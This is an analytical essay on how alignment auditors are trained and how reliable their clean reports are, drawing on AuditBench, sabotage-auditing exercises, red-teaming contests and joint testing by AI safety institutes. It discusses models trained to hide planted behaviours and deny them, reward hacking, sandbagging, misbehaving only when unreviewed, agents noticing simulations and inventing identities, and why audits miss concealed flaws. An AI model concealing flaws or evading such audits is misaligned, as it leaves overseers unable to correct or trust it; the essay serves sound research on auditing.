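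Financial auditors are a closer comparison than anaesthetists. Kahneman and Klein use them to illustrate "fractionated expertise", in which a professional is skilled at some parts of a job but not others. Neither the professional nor an observer can easily tell where the skill ends. An auditor who is expert with hard data, such as the money customers owe, may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud. The same could be true of someone who is excellent at jailbreaking chatbots but has never dealt with a model, or a company, that is hiding something.

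### Whether early mistakes are cheap

Mistakes on a planted model do very little harm because nobody depends on the answer. The organiser can also reveal the answer the same afternoon, so the team can learn from its mistakes quickly. Scanning a company's own product is riskier because a flaw that the team misses may reach customers. If nobody traces the resulting harm back to the scan, the team won't learn from the mistake.

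Low stakes may also remove some of what makes professionals careful. Kahneman and Klein note that people in fields with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to know the limits of their expertise. Weather forecasters and engineers, for example, typically resist requests to judge matters outside their field. Auditors similarly need to be willing to say that a test was inconclusive. A practice programme could encourage this by scoring a confident but wrong all-clear lower than an admission of uncertainty.

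### What a practice record is worth

Suppose a team has examined 20 models, each with a planted behaviour, and found the behaviour in 16. Its observed detection rate is 80%, but 20 cases is a small sample. A common way to allow for this is to start from a uniform prior, which treats every detection rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely before the results come in. After *s* successes in *n* attempts, the expected detection rate is then (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2). For this team it is 17/22, or about 77%, and there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies between about 58% and 92%.

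That figure helps show how much a clean report from the team lowers the chance that a model has a hidden problem. Suppose 20% of the models the team audits have a hidden problem, and it wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 models, 200 have a problem, of which the team finds 154 and misses 46. It also correctly passes 760 of the 800 sound models. Of its 806 clean reports, 46 are therefore on models with a problem, so a clean report lowers the chance of a hidden problem from 20% to about 6%.

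In general, if *p* is the chance of a problem before the audit, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the chance that remains after a clean report is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)].

The table applies this formula to other detection rates, with the same 20% starting chance and 5% false alarm rate.

| Detection rate | Flawed models missed, out of 200 | Clean reports, out of 1,000 models | Chance of a problem after a clean report |
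|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 190 | 950 | 20% |
| 22% | 156 | 916 | 17% |
| 37% | 126 | 886 | 14% |
| 51% | 98 | 858 | 11% |
| 77% | 46 | 806 | 6% |
| 90% | 20 | 780 | 3% |

If a team flags flawed and sound models equally often, as in the top row, its clean report leaves the chance that a model is flawed unchanged at 20%. The 37% row roughly matches the detection rate that Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 for an agent that could only chat with its targets, though the current version of their paper gives 35.5%. At 37%, a clean report lowers the chance only to about 14%. That report may look just as thorough as one from a team that finds 77% of problems, so readers need to know the detection rate to tell them apart.

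To show with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of planted behaviours, a team needs to find 29 in 29 practice targets. If its true rate were exactly 90%, its chance of doing so would be 0.9^29, or 4.7%. Its chance of finding 28 in a row would be 5.2%, which is just over the 5% limit. If the team misses one, it needs 46 targets in total.

A team that finds 95% of planted behaviours would still have only about a 23% chance of passing this test by finding all 29. The team also has to show, with 95% confidence, that its false alarm rate is at most 5%. To do that, it must examine 59 sound models without raising a false alarm, which brings the total to 88 practice targets.

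A perfect record on a few tests is much weaker evidence than it seems. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an internal exercise at Anthropic in which a researcher working with an automated auditing agent correctly identified three sabotaging models and two benign ones. By the formula above, finding three saboteurs out of three gives an expected detection rate of 80%, slightly higher than that of the team that found 16 out of 20. But an auditor with a true rate of 37% would find all three about one time in 20. The saboteurs also hadn't been trained to hide what they were doing, and the automated agent alone exposed only one of them.

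### When the audit is harder than the practice

These calculations assume that the models in the audit are similar to those in the practice set. If they are harder, the practice record overstates the detection rate, and clean reports are weaker evidence than the calculations imply. In *AuditBench*, the average success rate across all the tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. Under the same assumptions as before, a team whose detection rate fell by that much would believe that its clean reports lowered the chance of a problem to 11%, when the true figure was 17%. More practice on the easy group would make the team's estimate of its detection rate on those models more precise, but would not correct this error.

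Concealment does more damage because it changes which problems the audit misses. Suppose half of the 200 flawed models hide their flaws, and the team finds 77% of the ordinary flaws but only 10% of the hidden ones. It would miss 23 models with ordinary flaws and 90 with hidden ones. The chance of a problem after a clean report would be 13%, and four out of five of the flawed models that passed would be hiding their flaws.

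A clean report is evidence of safety only to the extent that the audit would have found a problem if there had been one. If the team is no more likely to flag a model that conceals a flaw than a sound model, a clean report provides no evidence about whether that flaw exists. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, warned in *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) that behavioural tests could at best prove that a dangerous capability was present, not that it was absent. It also noted that, through a selection effect, the models that pass every test may include some that are especially good at deceiving testers.

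The practice results may not be independent either. If one engineer planted all 20 behaviours in the same way, a trick that exposes one may expose most of the others, and 16 successes would be closer to one success repeated 16 times. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that benchmarks whose targets were all trained in the same way can create false confidence. Twenty targets made by five different methods would be a better test than 100 made by one.

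The same problem affects second opinions. If two teams each find 77% of problems and their misses are unrelated, two clean reports lower the chance of a hidden problem to about 1.4%. If both teams miss the same flaws, the second report adds almost nothing. Apollo Research recommends using several independent audits whose methods are as uncorrelated as possible. Staged adoption could make this harder, because auditors who all learn on the same tools in the same order may end up with the same blind spots.

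### The case for starting with hard targets

If easy practice transfers poorly and produces a misleading record, perhaps future auditors should skip it and start with realistic targets whose flaws are hidden. On this view, easy stages take months that a team could spend on the real task, and the models change in the meantime. Easy stages also teach habits that the team later has to unlearn, such as trusting a pass rate or expecting a flaw to show up within a few messages. Plott and colleagues describe the risk that trainees who begin with a simplified task will learn a version of it that differs from the full task.

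A small study of visual learning, *Differences in the Time Course of Learning for Hard Compared to Easy Training*, lends this view some support. One group practiced telling apart patterns that differed a lot, and another practiced with patterns that differed only a little. After three sessions, both groups had improved on the hard patterns, but the group that had trained on them improved more. The group with easy training had been close to its best from the first session and had little left to learn. Similarly, a team that finds every planted flaw in its first week on easy targets can't raise its scores any further, so they won't show whether the team is still improving or which members are most skilled.

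The main reply is that a beginner who starts with a hard target cannot tell a broken test from a safe model. Suppose a new auditor gives a model 50 opportunities to sabotage code and it takes none. The model may be safe, but the simulated tools may also have failed, the opportunities may have been too well hidden to notice, the judge may have misread the transcripts, or the model may have realised it was being tested. Even Anthropic's staff had to read transcripts to distinguish between these explanations after they revised Petri's scenarios. If the target is easy and known to misbehave, a score of zero means something is wrong with the test.

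The training research gives this reply some support. In the pooled experiments, novices gained from starting at lower difficulty. Novices who had to explore a task freely did about one standard deviation worse than those with more guidance, whereas experienced trainees did better with more freedom. In *Generalization of Skill for a Working Memory Recognition Procedure in Children*, children also did better on a harder memory task if they had started with an easier one. This result conflicts with the study of visual patterns, though neither study's task is much like auditing. One likely reason for the conflict is that the right starting point depends on whether the learner can make any sense of the hard task.

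Discouragement is another risk. Hogarth and colleagues describe a "hot stove" effect, in which people avoid an option after one bad experience and so never find out that it would have served them well later. A team that gets nothing useful from white-box tools in its first month may return to scanners for good. Hard practice targets are also scarce. Sheshadri and colleagues note that human auditors cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer, so a hard target is mostly wasted on beginners who fail to understand it.

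These replies justify only a short easy stage. Beginners need easy targets until they can recognise when a test is broken, and after that the evidence favours making the work harder as soon as their results allow. They should also look for some concealed flaws early, with someone there to reveal the answers, before a run of easy successes persuades them that they would have found those flaws too. Experienced teams can also use easy targets to check their tests. Before investigating an unfamiliar model, they can run the same test on a model with a known flaw. If the test misses that flaw, a clean result on the unfamiliar model is very little evidence that the model is free of it.

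## Experiments with planted problems

When researchers plant a flaw in a model, they can score an audit against a known answer, but that answer is incomplete if training also introduces flaws they didn't intend. While building AuditBench, a set of 56 flawed models, Sheshadri and colleagues found that a bug in their training data had taught some models to write a fake user message after their own reply. This happened in about a fifth of the audit transcripts they sampled. An auditor who reported this real flaw would have received no credit, because it was not the planted one. The researchers retrained the affected models and repeated their experiments, so their figures differ slightly from those they first published.

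A planted behaviour can also turn out weaker than intended. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) screened 13 of the smaller models released alongside the main AuditBench set and kept only the seven that clearly showed their planted behaviour. If the other six did not show theirs at all, an auditor who perfectly described how all 13 models actually behave would score 54% when graded against the intended behaviours.

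### Four teams and one hidden objective

Much of this work builds on an auditing game that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. They trained a model to exploit errors in the scoring that developers use to train AI models (reward hacking) and to conceal that objective. Human teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, three of the four teams found the hidden objective.

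The game shows that people can sometimes find a concealed objective in a language model, but it is weak evidence of how often they succeed. With the same uniform prior as for a practice record, three successes in four give an expected success rate of 67%, with a 95% range from about 28% to 95%, and that range applies only to this model. The results also don't show what the successful teams did better, because teams can differ in access, tools, talent and previous practice, and four results are too few to separate these explanations.

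People can play such a game only once, so Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the human teams with an AI agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. The agent solved the game in 13% of runs, and in 42% when the researchers pooled many parallel runs. If the runs had been independent and pooling had lost no correct answers, four runs would have been enough to reach 42%, since 1 − 0.87^4 is about 43%. Probably many runs failed in the same way, or pooling lost correct answers. Another agent from the same project held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten behaviours planted in other test models.

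Detection also depends on the kind of problem. In a separate exercise at AISI, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

### AuditBench: 56 models and 11,648 audits

AuditBench replaces the single game with a large set of target models and an auditor that keeps no memory between attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 targets from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and gave each of them one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in almost every reply. Others appear only in narrow circumstances. For example, some models give purely positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, and others express scepticism about regulating AI only when specific legislation comes up.

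The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. Half of the models learned from 6,000 conversations, 3,000 of which demonstrated the behaviour. The other half learned from 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that, at this stage, the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and the conversation-trained ones on about 9%.

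A second round of training taught all the models not to confess their planted behaviours. The milder version trained them to imitate evasive replies. The stronger version, known as KTO, also penalised confessions and cut the confession rates to about 2% and 1%. Combining the 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two kinds of training against confession produced 56 models.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could chat with the target in all 13 configurations, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to name up to ten behaviours it suspected, and another AI model checked whether any of them matched the planted one. The plan was to run 16 audits of every target in every configuration, or 11,648 in total.

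Three of the tools were unusual ways of prompting. Prefilling forces the target's reply to begin with words the auditor chooses. User sampling makes the target write the user's next message instead of its own. Text completion drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text. The agent could use these one prompt at a time or in a scaffolded version, where a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and ran them all.

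| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, one prompt at a time | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Reports from Petri's default tests | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three prompting techniques made no difference on their own but a large one when a helper model applied them. Part of that gain probably came from the larger number of replies, because the 25,000-token limit did not count tool output. An agent that called a scaffolded tool could get 100 replies while using only the tokens of one short request.

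How the researchers planted the behaviours mattered even more. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of audits of document-trained models with the milder training against confession, and in 82.6% of those with the stronger training. Since its overall average was 58.0%, its success rate on conversation-trained models must have been about 31%. A model that has learned about itself from documents tends to produce similar text when asked to continue raw text. Nobody knows whether a flaw that arose by accident in ordinary training could be exposed the same way, so an auditor can't count on a success rate of 58%, or even 31%, in real work.

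White-box tools helped on the easiest targets, the document-trained models with milder training. They made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with milder training, and they made the agent do worse on conversation-trained models with stronger training, the hardest group. In that group, nine of the 12 extra tools left the agent less successful than ordinary chat did, and the best improved its success rate by only 2.1 points.

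Results for some models differed sharply from the averages. On one of the models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in one of 16 audits with chat alone, in eight with a sparse autoencoder, which showed it features related to AI governance, and in 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the scaffolded black-box tools led to success in 15 audits each, so even for this model an auditor would not have needed access to the internals.

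### Ten guesses and no sound models

An agent that may name ten behaviours can be wrong about nine and still score a success. In a real audit, the developer would have to investigate those nine false accusations. The benchmark also includes no models without problems, so it can't measure how often the agent would report a problem where none exists.

The ten guesses make AuditBench harder to use for training, because the list of 14 behaviours is public. A person who had read the list and named ten at random would succeed 71% of the time without sending the target a message, which beats the best tool in the table. The agent did not have the list, so this does not undermine its scores. But a human team that practised on some of these models and was tested on others would improve partly by learning what the researchers like to plant, and that part of the improvement would not carry over to a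 new behaviour.

The exercise at Anthropic with three saboteurs and two benign models gives a little evidence on false alarms. The human auditor had to give a probability of sabotage for each model rather than a list of suspicions. Treutlein and colleagues report probabilities above 97% for the three saboteurs and below 50% for the two benign models. The benign models had raised some warning signs, including a misleading report from one of them while it was monitoring another AI, but the auditor could not find further clear examples of bad behaviour. The auditor judged these difficult cases well, but there were only two of them, and an auditor who wrongly flagged half of all benign models would still clear both a quarter of the time.

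### The gap between a tool and its user

Several AuditBench tools produced good evidence, but the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. They measured it by running each tool on a fixed set of inputs, without the agent, and asking a judge model whether the output pointed to the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well here did little for the agent's success rate. The judge was given the answer, which makes clues much easier to recognise, so some of the gap exists because checking an idea is easier than coming up with one. The transcripts suggest three causes.

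The simplest explanation is that the agent did not use its tools enough, or used them badly. In two thirds of the audits that offered text completion, the agent never called it. The plain version found some behaviours in only about 15% of audits, although the scaffolded version found them reliably with the same underlying technique. When the agent had prefilling, it often started the target's reply with words the target would have said anyway, which wastes the technique.

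A tool can also distract its user from a method that works. Agents that read Petri's reports questioned the target about a third as often as agents with no extra tool. Half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the reports, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to most of the planted behaviours. The agent found the animal-welfare behaviour in 60 of 64 audits with chat alone, but in 37 with Petri's reports. Honesty steering did more harm, because steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the agent then investigated them.

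The last cause, and the hardest to fix, is that the agent often could not work out what the evidence meant, even when it had the right evidence. Some targets cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the visible tests. A sparse autoencoder showed the agent features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong hint, but the agent asked the target general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. In another case, Petri's summaries explicitly described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent attributed this to flattery.

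Human auditors have an advantage here, at least for now. In the sabotage exercise, an automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, but its averaged scores and overall report obscured the incriminating ones for two of the three saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues found that the summaries of individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage correctly. The human auditor caught both models by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. That auditor does the same job in Anthropic's pre-release audits, so a beginner with the same software might not do as well.

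### What this means for the order of tools

Teams usually adopt auditing agents and white-box tools last. On AuditBench, however, ordinary chat beat reports from an auditing agent, and well-organised prompting beat every white-box tool. A team that had abandoned prompting for these later tools would have done worse.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Petri. The agent received reports from the first version's default seeds, which mostly concern opportunities for high-stakes sabotage, whereas most of the planted behaviours are things like flattery or invented citations. A skilled user would have written new seeds. Even so, the agent found one behaviour, deferring to users who are wrong, in 41 of 64 audits with Petri's reports and 17 without them. Such results suggest that it is more useful to learn what each tool is good for than to rank the tools from basic to advanced.

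The experiments also show that a list of a team's tools reveals little about its ability. The agent with plain text completion and the agent with the scaffolded version had the same technique available, but their success rates differed by 23 percentage points. For a human team, the equivalent of scaffolding would be a written procedure for trying at least 100 varied prompts, recording which ones produced something odd, and writing down several explanations before testing any of them. Teams can practise this with simple tools. It is uncertain whether people share the weaknesses of a small AI model, though people are also known to ignore new tools and chase false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents become more capable.

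Advanced tools can still detect problems that prompting misses. Kane and colleagues trained five models to misbehave only when their instructions implied that nobody would review their replies. Ten prompting attacks could not distinguish these models from sound ones. The researchers then trained each model briefly on open examples of the suspected behaviour, allowing only a small share of its parameters to change. Models that already had the hidden behaviour picked it up faster than sound models did. When 5% of the parameters could change, the method distinguished all five flawed models from their sound counterparts.

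The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted, an open Qwen model's tendency to claim it had run code when it had not. But the auditor has to suspect a behaviour before preparing the examples, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit. The method can confirm good hypotheses that prompting could not confirm, so it is most useful to a team that has already learned to produce them.

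### Do human testers improve with practice?

AuditBench can't show whether practice helps. Red-teaming competitions look like a better source of evidence, since thousands of people have worked through increasingly difficult levels and the organisers kept logs.

Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a site that hosts challenges against protected AI systems. About 41% of the users never solved anything. One numbered series asks users to extract a secret text from a chatbot:

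| Level | Users who tried it | Share who solved it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 394 | 73% |
| 2 | 287 | 72% |
| 3 | 222 | 51% |
| 4 | 200 | 48% |
| 5 | 165 | 47% |
| 6 | 122 | 45% |

This table shows only the net result of at least three effects. The later levels are presumably harder, which lowers the success rate. The people who stay have had more practice, which should raise it. The people who leave are probably weaker on average, so their departure also raises the rate, even if no one has learned anything.

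The last of these can be large. Suppose 100 people start, half with an 80% chance of solving any level and half with a 20% chance. On the first level 50 succeed, 40 of them from the stronger half. If only those 50 attempt a second, equally difficult level, 34 of them will solve it, so the success rate rises from 50% to 68% without anyone improving. In another Crucible series, the success rate rose from 82% on the first level to 95% on the second, while the number of users fell from 457 to 358. An organiser could easily present that rise as evidence of learning.

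The same problem affects comparisons of tools. Users who automated their attacks solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, against 47.6% for those who worked by hand. But people who can automate attacks may be better at the task anyway. They also made far more attempts, averaging about 470 in an automated session against eight in a manual one. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge a further bias, since people rarely bother to automate a challenge they can solve in a few minutes.

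Gandalf, a game in which players try to get a password out of a chatbot, comes closer to a proper test. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players of a special version. After two easy levels, players met three defences in random order: a filter for certain words, a second AI model that checked the conversation, and longer instructions for the chatbot. The final level combined all three.

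Everyone who reached that level had already beaten each defence separately, but only between 2.9% and 6.4% of them beat the combination, depending on the version of the game. Beating the separate defences was therefore a very poor predictor of beating them together, which is consistent with training research on tasks whose parts have to be done at the same time. This does not prove that the earlier practice was useless, because a combined defence is harder and some of the players who failed may have given up early.

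Pfister and colleagues randomised the order so that they could compare defences, but the same design could measure learning. Among players who beat all three middle levels, researchers could compare how many prompts the word filter took when it came first and when it came third. If practice makes no difference and the order does not affect who gives up, the numbers should be about the same. Fewer prompts when the filter came third would be evidence of learning. This comparison is impossible in a game with a fixed order, because everyone who meets a given level has had the same amount of practice.

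Some competition data can't show whether people improve with practice. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest with ten challenges that collected more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 participants. Of the prompts people tried on the practice page, 7.7% worked, compared with 83.2% of those they formally submitted. People naturally submitted prompts they had already seen work, so this gap isn't evidence that they improved. The practice prompts are also anonymous, so nobody can follow one person from first attempt to last.

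All these contests measure attack, the part of the work where feedback is quick. The players know there is something to extract, so the competition logs contain no cases where a player correctly concluded that there was nothing to find.

### The missing trial

No published study appears to have compared auditing teams trained in stages with teams trained directly on hard targets. Such a trial would be expensive but not complicated.

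The organisers would recruit teams that can program but have never audited a model, and assign them at random to one of two courses of equal length. The staged group would start with a scanner and move through multi-turn attacks and auditing agents to white-box tools, advancing when its results justified it. The direct group would investigate models with concealed flaws from the first week. Both groups would get the same coaching and learn the correct answer after every practice audit, because otherwise the trial might only show that feedback helps.

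Every team would then audit the same kinds of new models, some flawed and some sound, and give one verdict on each, with a probability. The planted behaviours, and preferably the methods of planting them, should differ from those in the practice sets. A second test a few months later would show whether any advantage lasts.

The number of teams depends on how large a difference the organisers want to detect. Suppose the direct group finds half of the planted flaws and staged training would raise this to 65%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

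*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

audits of flawed models, where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two detection rates. With 0.50 and 0.65, *n* is 167.

This formula assumes that all audits are independent, but audits by the same team are correlated because a good team tends to do well on all of them. The usual correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of audits per team and *ρ* is the intra-team correlation. *ρ* ranges from 0, if a team's audits are no more alike than those of different teams, to 1, if they all have the same result. The table uses a correlation of 0.1.

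| Flawed models audited by each team | Teams needed in each group | Audits in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 167 | 167 |
| 5 | 47 | 235 |
| 10 | 32 | 320 |
| 20 | 25 | 500 |

Ten audits per team is a reasonable compromise, since doubling that number would reduce each group by only seven teams. If the correlation were 0.3 instead of 0.1, a trial with ten audits per team would need 62 teams per group. If the correlation were 0.1 but staged training raised detection only from 50% to 55%, the trial would need almost 300 teams per group, so a trial with 32 per group could easily miss a modest benefit.

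Each team should also examine about ten sound models, because a training course that raised both the detection rate and the false alarm rate might only have made its teams more suspicious. With 32 teams per group, that number of models would be enough to detect a difference between false alarm rates of 5% and 15%.

The whole trial would then involve 64 teams and 1,280 audits, compared with four teams in the 2025 game. If a team of two needed a day for each audit, the audits alone would take 2,560 person-days, or about 12 years of one person's working time. The organisers could reduce this by testing individuals instead of teams, but they would then learn nothing about how people divide up an investigation.

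A pilot with AI agents would be far cheaper than a human trial. Researchers could let agents carry notes from one audit to the next, give some a staged series of targets and others only hard ones, and run thousands of audits in both groups. The results might not hold for people, but they would help the organisers choose suitable targets. A human trial could not distinguish the groups if the models were so easy that both found everything or so hard that neither found anything.

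## Joint exercises and pilot programmes

Without a controlled trial, the best place to look for the effects of staged practice is a group of testers who have worked together on increasingly hard tasks. Government AI institutes have done roughly this. In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed an international network of these institutes, and by July 2025 its members had tested AI models together three times. The first test covered school mathematics, the second safeguards in ten languages, and the third AI agents. In July 2026, the network published its first guidance for other testers.

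The institutes held the exercises to agree on common methods. They did not design them as a training course, and nobody had to pass one exercise to join the next. But many of the same people took part as the tasks became harder, and no product launch depended on their results.

### A score that was six points too low

In the November 2024 exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public benchmarks, including GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text doesn't answer. Both were probably saturated, meaning that good models score too highly for the test to separate them. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) accepted this because it wanted to learn about joint testing rather than about the model.

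On GSM8K, the American team measured the model's accuracy at 96.4%, the British team at 94.8% and the Singaporean team at 89.9%. All three teams had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean teams had used the same eight examples. The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to output parsing, which is how the software extracts the final answer from a reply, and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After they aligned these settings, the Singaporean team's score rose to 96.2%.

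Singapore's first result put the model's error rate at 10.1%, and the corrected result put it at 3.8%, so about three fifths of the apparent mistakes came from the test. The first score, 89.9%, looks plausible on its own, and a team working alone might have published it. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the same error would make a model look less capable, and therefore safer, than it was.

On SQuAD2.0, the teams deliberately used different prompts. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall in one figure.

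| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 0 | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | 4 | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | 0 | Yes | Detailed and tuned to the test | 82.7 |

These scores measure different things, so debugging would not make them agree. The British score is closer to what a user would get with little effort, and the American score is closer to what the model can do when someone works at it. An auditor looking for dangerous capabilities usually needs the American score, because a determined attacker will also put in the work. The comparison can't show which of the American team's choices helped, because the reasoning and the instructions changed together.

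The network concluded that teams should write down their methods before testing and consider reporting the range of scores that different prompts produce. These useful lessons took a few weeks' work on an old benchmark. The teams could also compare their results and find out why they differed, which gave them quick, accurate feedback that testers rarely get.

### Safeguards in ten languages

The next exercise, which the network reported in February 2025, tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. The institutes assembled up to 699 prompts per language, covering privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. Singapore ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and used a third model to judge the replies. Staff at the institutes then checked the replies in languages they knew.

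In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report that human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were generally a little weaker outside English, and weakest against jailbreaks. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models handled only about half the jailbreak prompts acceptably.

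The judge model disagreed with the reviewers on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages, including 18.9% in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Most often, the judge treated a reply as safe because it opened with a warning, even though it went on to give harmful help. The judge's scores were fairly similar across languages, so a team with no Telugu speakers would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

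Some prompts also did not work as tests in other countries. Canadian staff reviewed the Cantonese replies with Hong Kong immigrants in Canada in mind. One prompt depended on T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land* being under copyright, but the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016. Helping a Canadian user copy the poem would not have been wrong, but a fixed scoring rule could still have counted it as a violation.

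A smaller part of the exercise tested Mistral Large on hacking tasks. This time the institutes agreed on every prompting strategy before they started. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this "saved time" compared with November. This is the closest the network's accounts come to claiming that practice made the teams better. But the network doesn't give a figure for the time saved, and saving time doesn't mean the teams made fewer mistakes.

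Agreeing on everything beforehand can hide mistakes. If all three teams had used Singapore's parser in November, they might all have reported a score of about 90%, and nobody would have looked for an error. A joint exercise therefore needs some independent runs before the teams align their settings. The language exercise kept a few independent runs, since Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests themselves.

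### From replies to agents

In the July 2025 exercise, the institutes tested agents that could use tools. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the work on hacking. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the fraud and leakage test had about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. These were mostly translations of the same 156 tasks, so the test covered far fewer than 1,500 different situations. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way.

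In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In others, the user made an innocent request, but a file or web page the agent had to read contained a malicious instruction. In a third kind, the user meant no harm but was careless, for example by asking the agent to post a batch of tweets, one of which contained a password.

The simulated tools introduced errors that the earlier exercises could not have exposed. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fake GitHub search that rejected a search format the real site accepts, so agents that knew the real site could fail. Translators sometimes changed a name in a task but not in the tool that had to look it up. Some agents also noticed that they were in a simulation. One made up personal details for a false identity and added that people should use such simulations responsibly.

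Agents could not complete about 30% of the innocent tasks in English, and on some tasks the scoring rules counted technical failure as unsafe behaviour. The average pass rates of 46% for one model and 23% for the other are therefore hard to interpret, because they reflect caution, skill and faults in the test.

Two judge models graded the agents and disagreed with the human reviewers in 23% and 28% of cases on average. The judges were more lenient than the reviewers in most languages. For instance, when an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask for more details, the reviewers failed it for starting, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

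In the hacking tests, staff from the UK, the EU and Australia ran two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and Intercode. In 13% to 40% of failed tasks, the model had run into a fault in its simulated computer, such as a missing file. Suppose a model solves 40 tasks out of 100 and meets such faults on 40% of the 60 it fails. In a working environment, it would have solved between 40 and 64. The true figure may be near the bottom of that range, because the tasks could still be solved in other ways, but the test can't show whether it is.

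The testers also found that doubling Model E's token allowance on Cybench let it solve almost no additional tasks, because it had been spending its tokens unproductively. A beginner could easily have concluded that the original allowance of 2.5 million tokens was too small, since the model used it up about 81% of the time on the tasks it failed. This finding may already be out of date, as the network's 2026 guidance refers readers to other British work in which larger allowances did raise success rates on hacking tasks.

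One mistake reached publication. UK AISI reports that Model F became less accurate when the testers increased the randomness of its output, while Model E was largely unaffected. Seah and colleagues report the reverse. Somebody probably swapped the labels. This does little harm when both models are anonymous, but it could be serious in an audit that named them.

### Which lessons the institutes acted on

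The language and agent exercises allow a rough check on whether the institutes learned from the first exercise, since 33 of the 46 contributors named in the full report on the language exercise also appear in the report on the agent exercise. The table compares what the institutes recommended after the language exercise with what they did in the fraud and leakage tests.

| Recommendation from the language exercise | What happened in the fraud and leakage tests |
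|---|---|
| Try different judge models | The institutes used two judges |
| Have people review replies blind | They moved the judges' verdicts to a separate sheet, although reviewers could still consult it |
| Use more detailed labels | They added ratings for language, clarity, invented content and logical consistency |
| Test the judge's instructions thoroughly | The first version listed only kinds of failure, and they had to rewrite it |
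| Agree on how to treat borderline cases | They discussed these cases, but reviewers still reached different verdicts on the same behaviour |
| Run every test several times | They again based the main results on a single run |

The institutes changed their procedures in response to experience, but they acted on some lessons only partly and hardly acted on the advice about repeated runs. The hacking tests showed why repetition matters. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some of its ten attempts but not on others, and Model E did the same on 39. So for about half of the tasks, the result of a single attempt depended partly on luck. Averaging over many tasks reduces the effect of luck on an overall score, but a reviewer who sees an agent resist a malicious instruction once can't assume that it would do so again.

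None of the published accounts measures whether the people who returned made fewer mistakes, and the pass rates can't show this either. The best result for any model and type of risk was about 99% in the language exercise and 60% to 70% in the agent exercise, but the models, tasks and scoring rules all differed. Seah and colleagues warn that the results are not directly comparable, though they think agents may be harder to make safe. Even if the rates had risen, the most likely explanation would have been safer models or easier tasks.

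The judges' disagreement with human reviewers also rose, which may be partly due to better procedure. In the language exercise, reviewers could apparently see the judge's verdicts, and some probably accepted verdicts they would otherwise have questioned. Moving the verdicts to another sheet would then have increased the recorded disagreement even if the judges were no worse.

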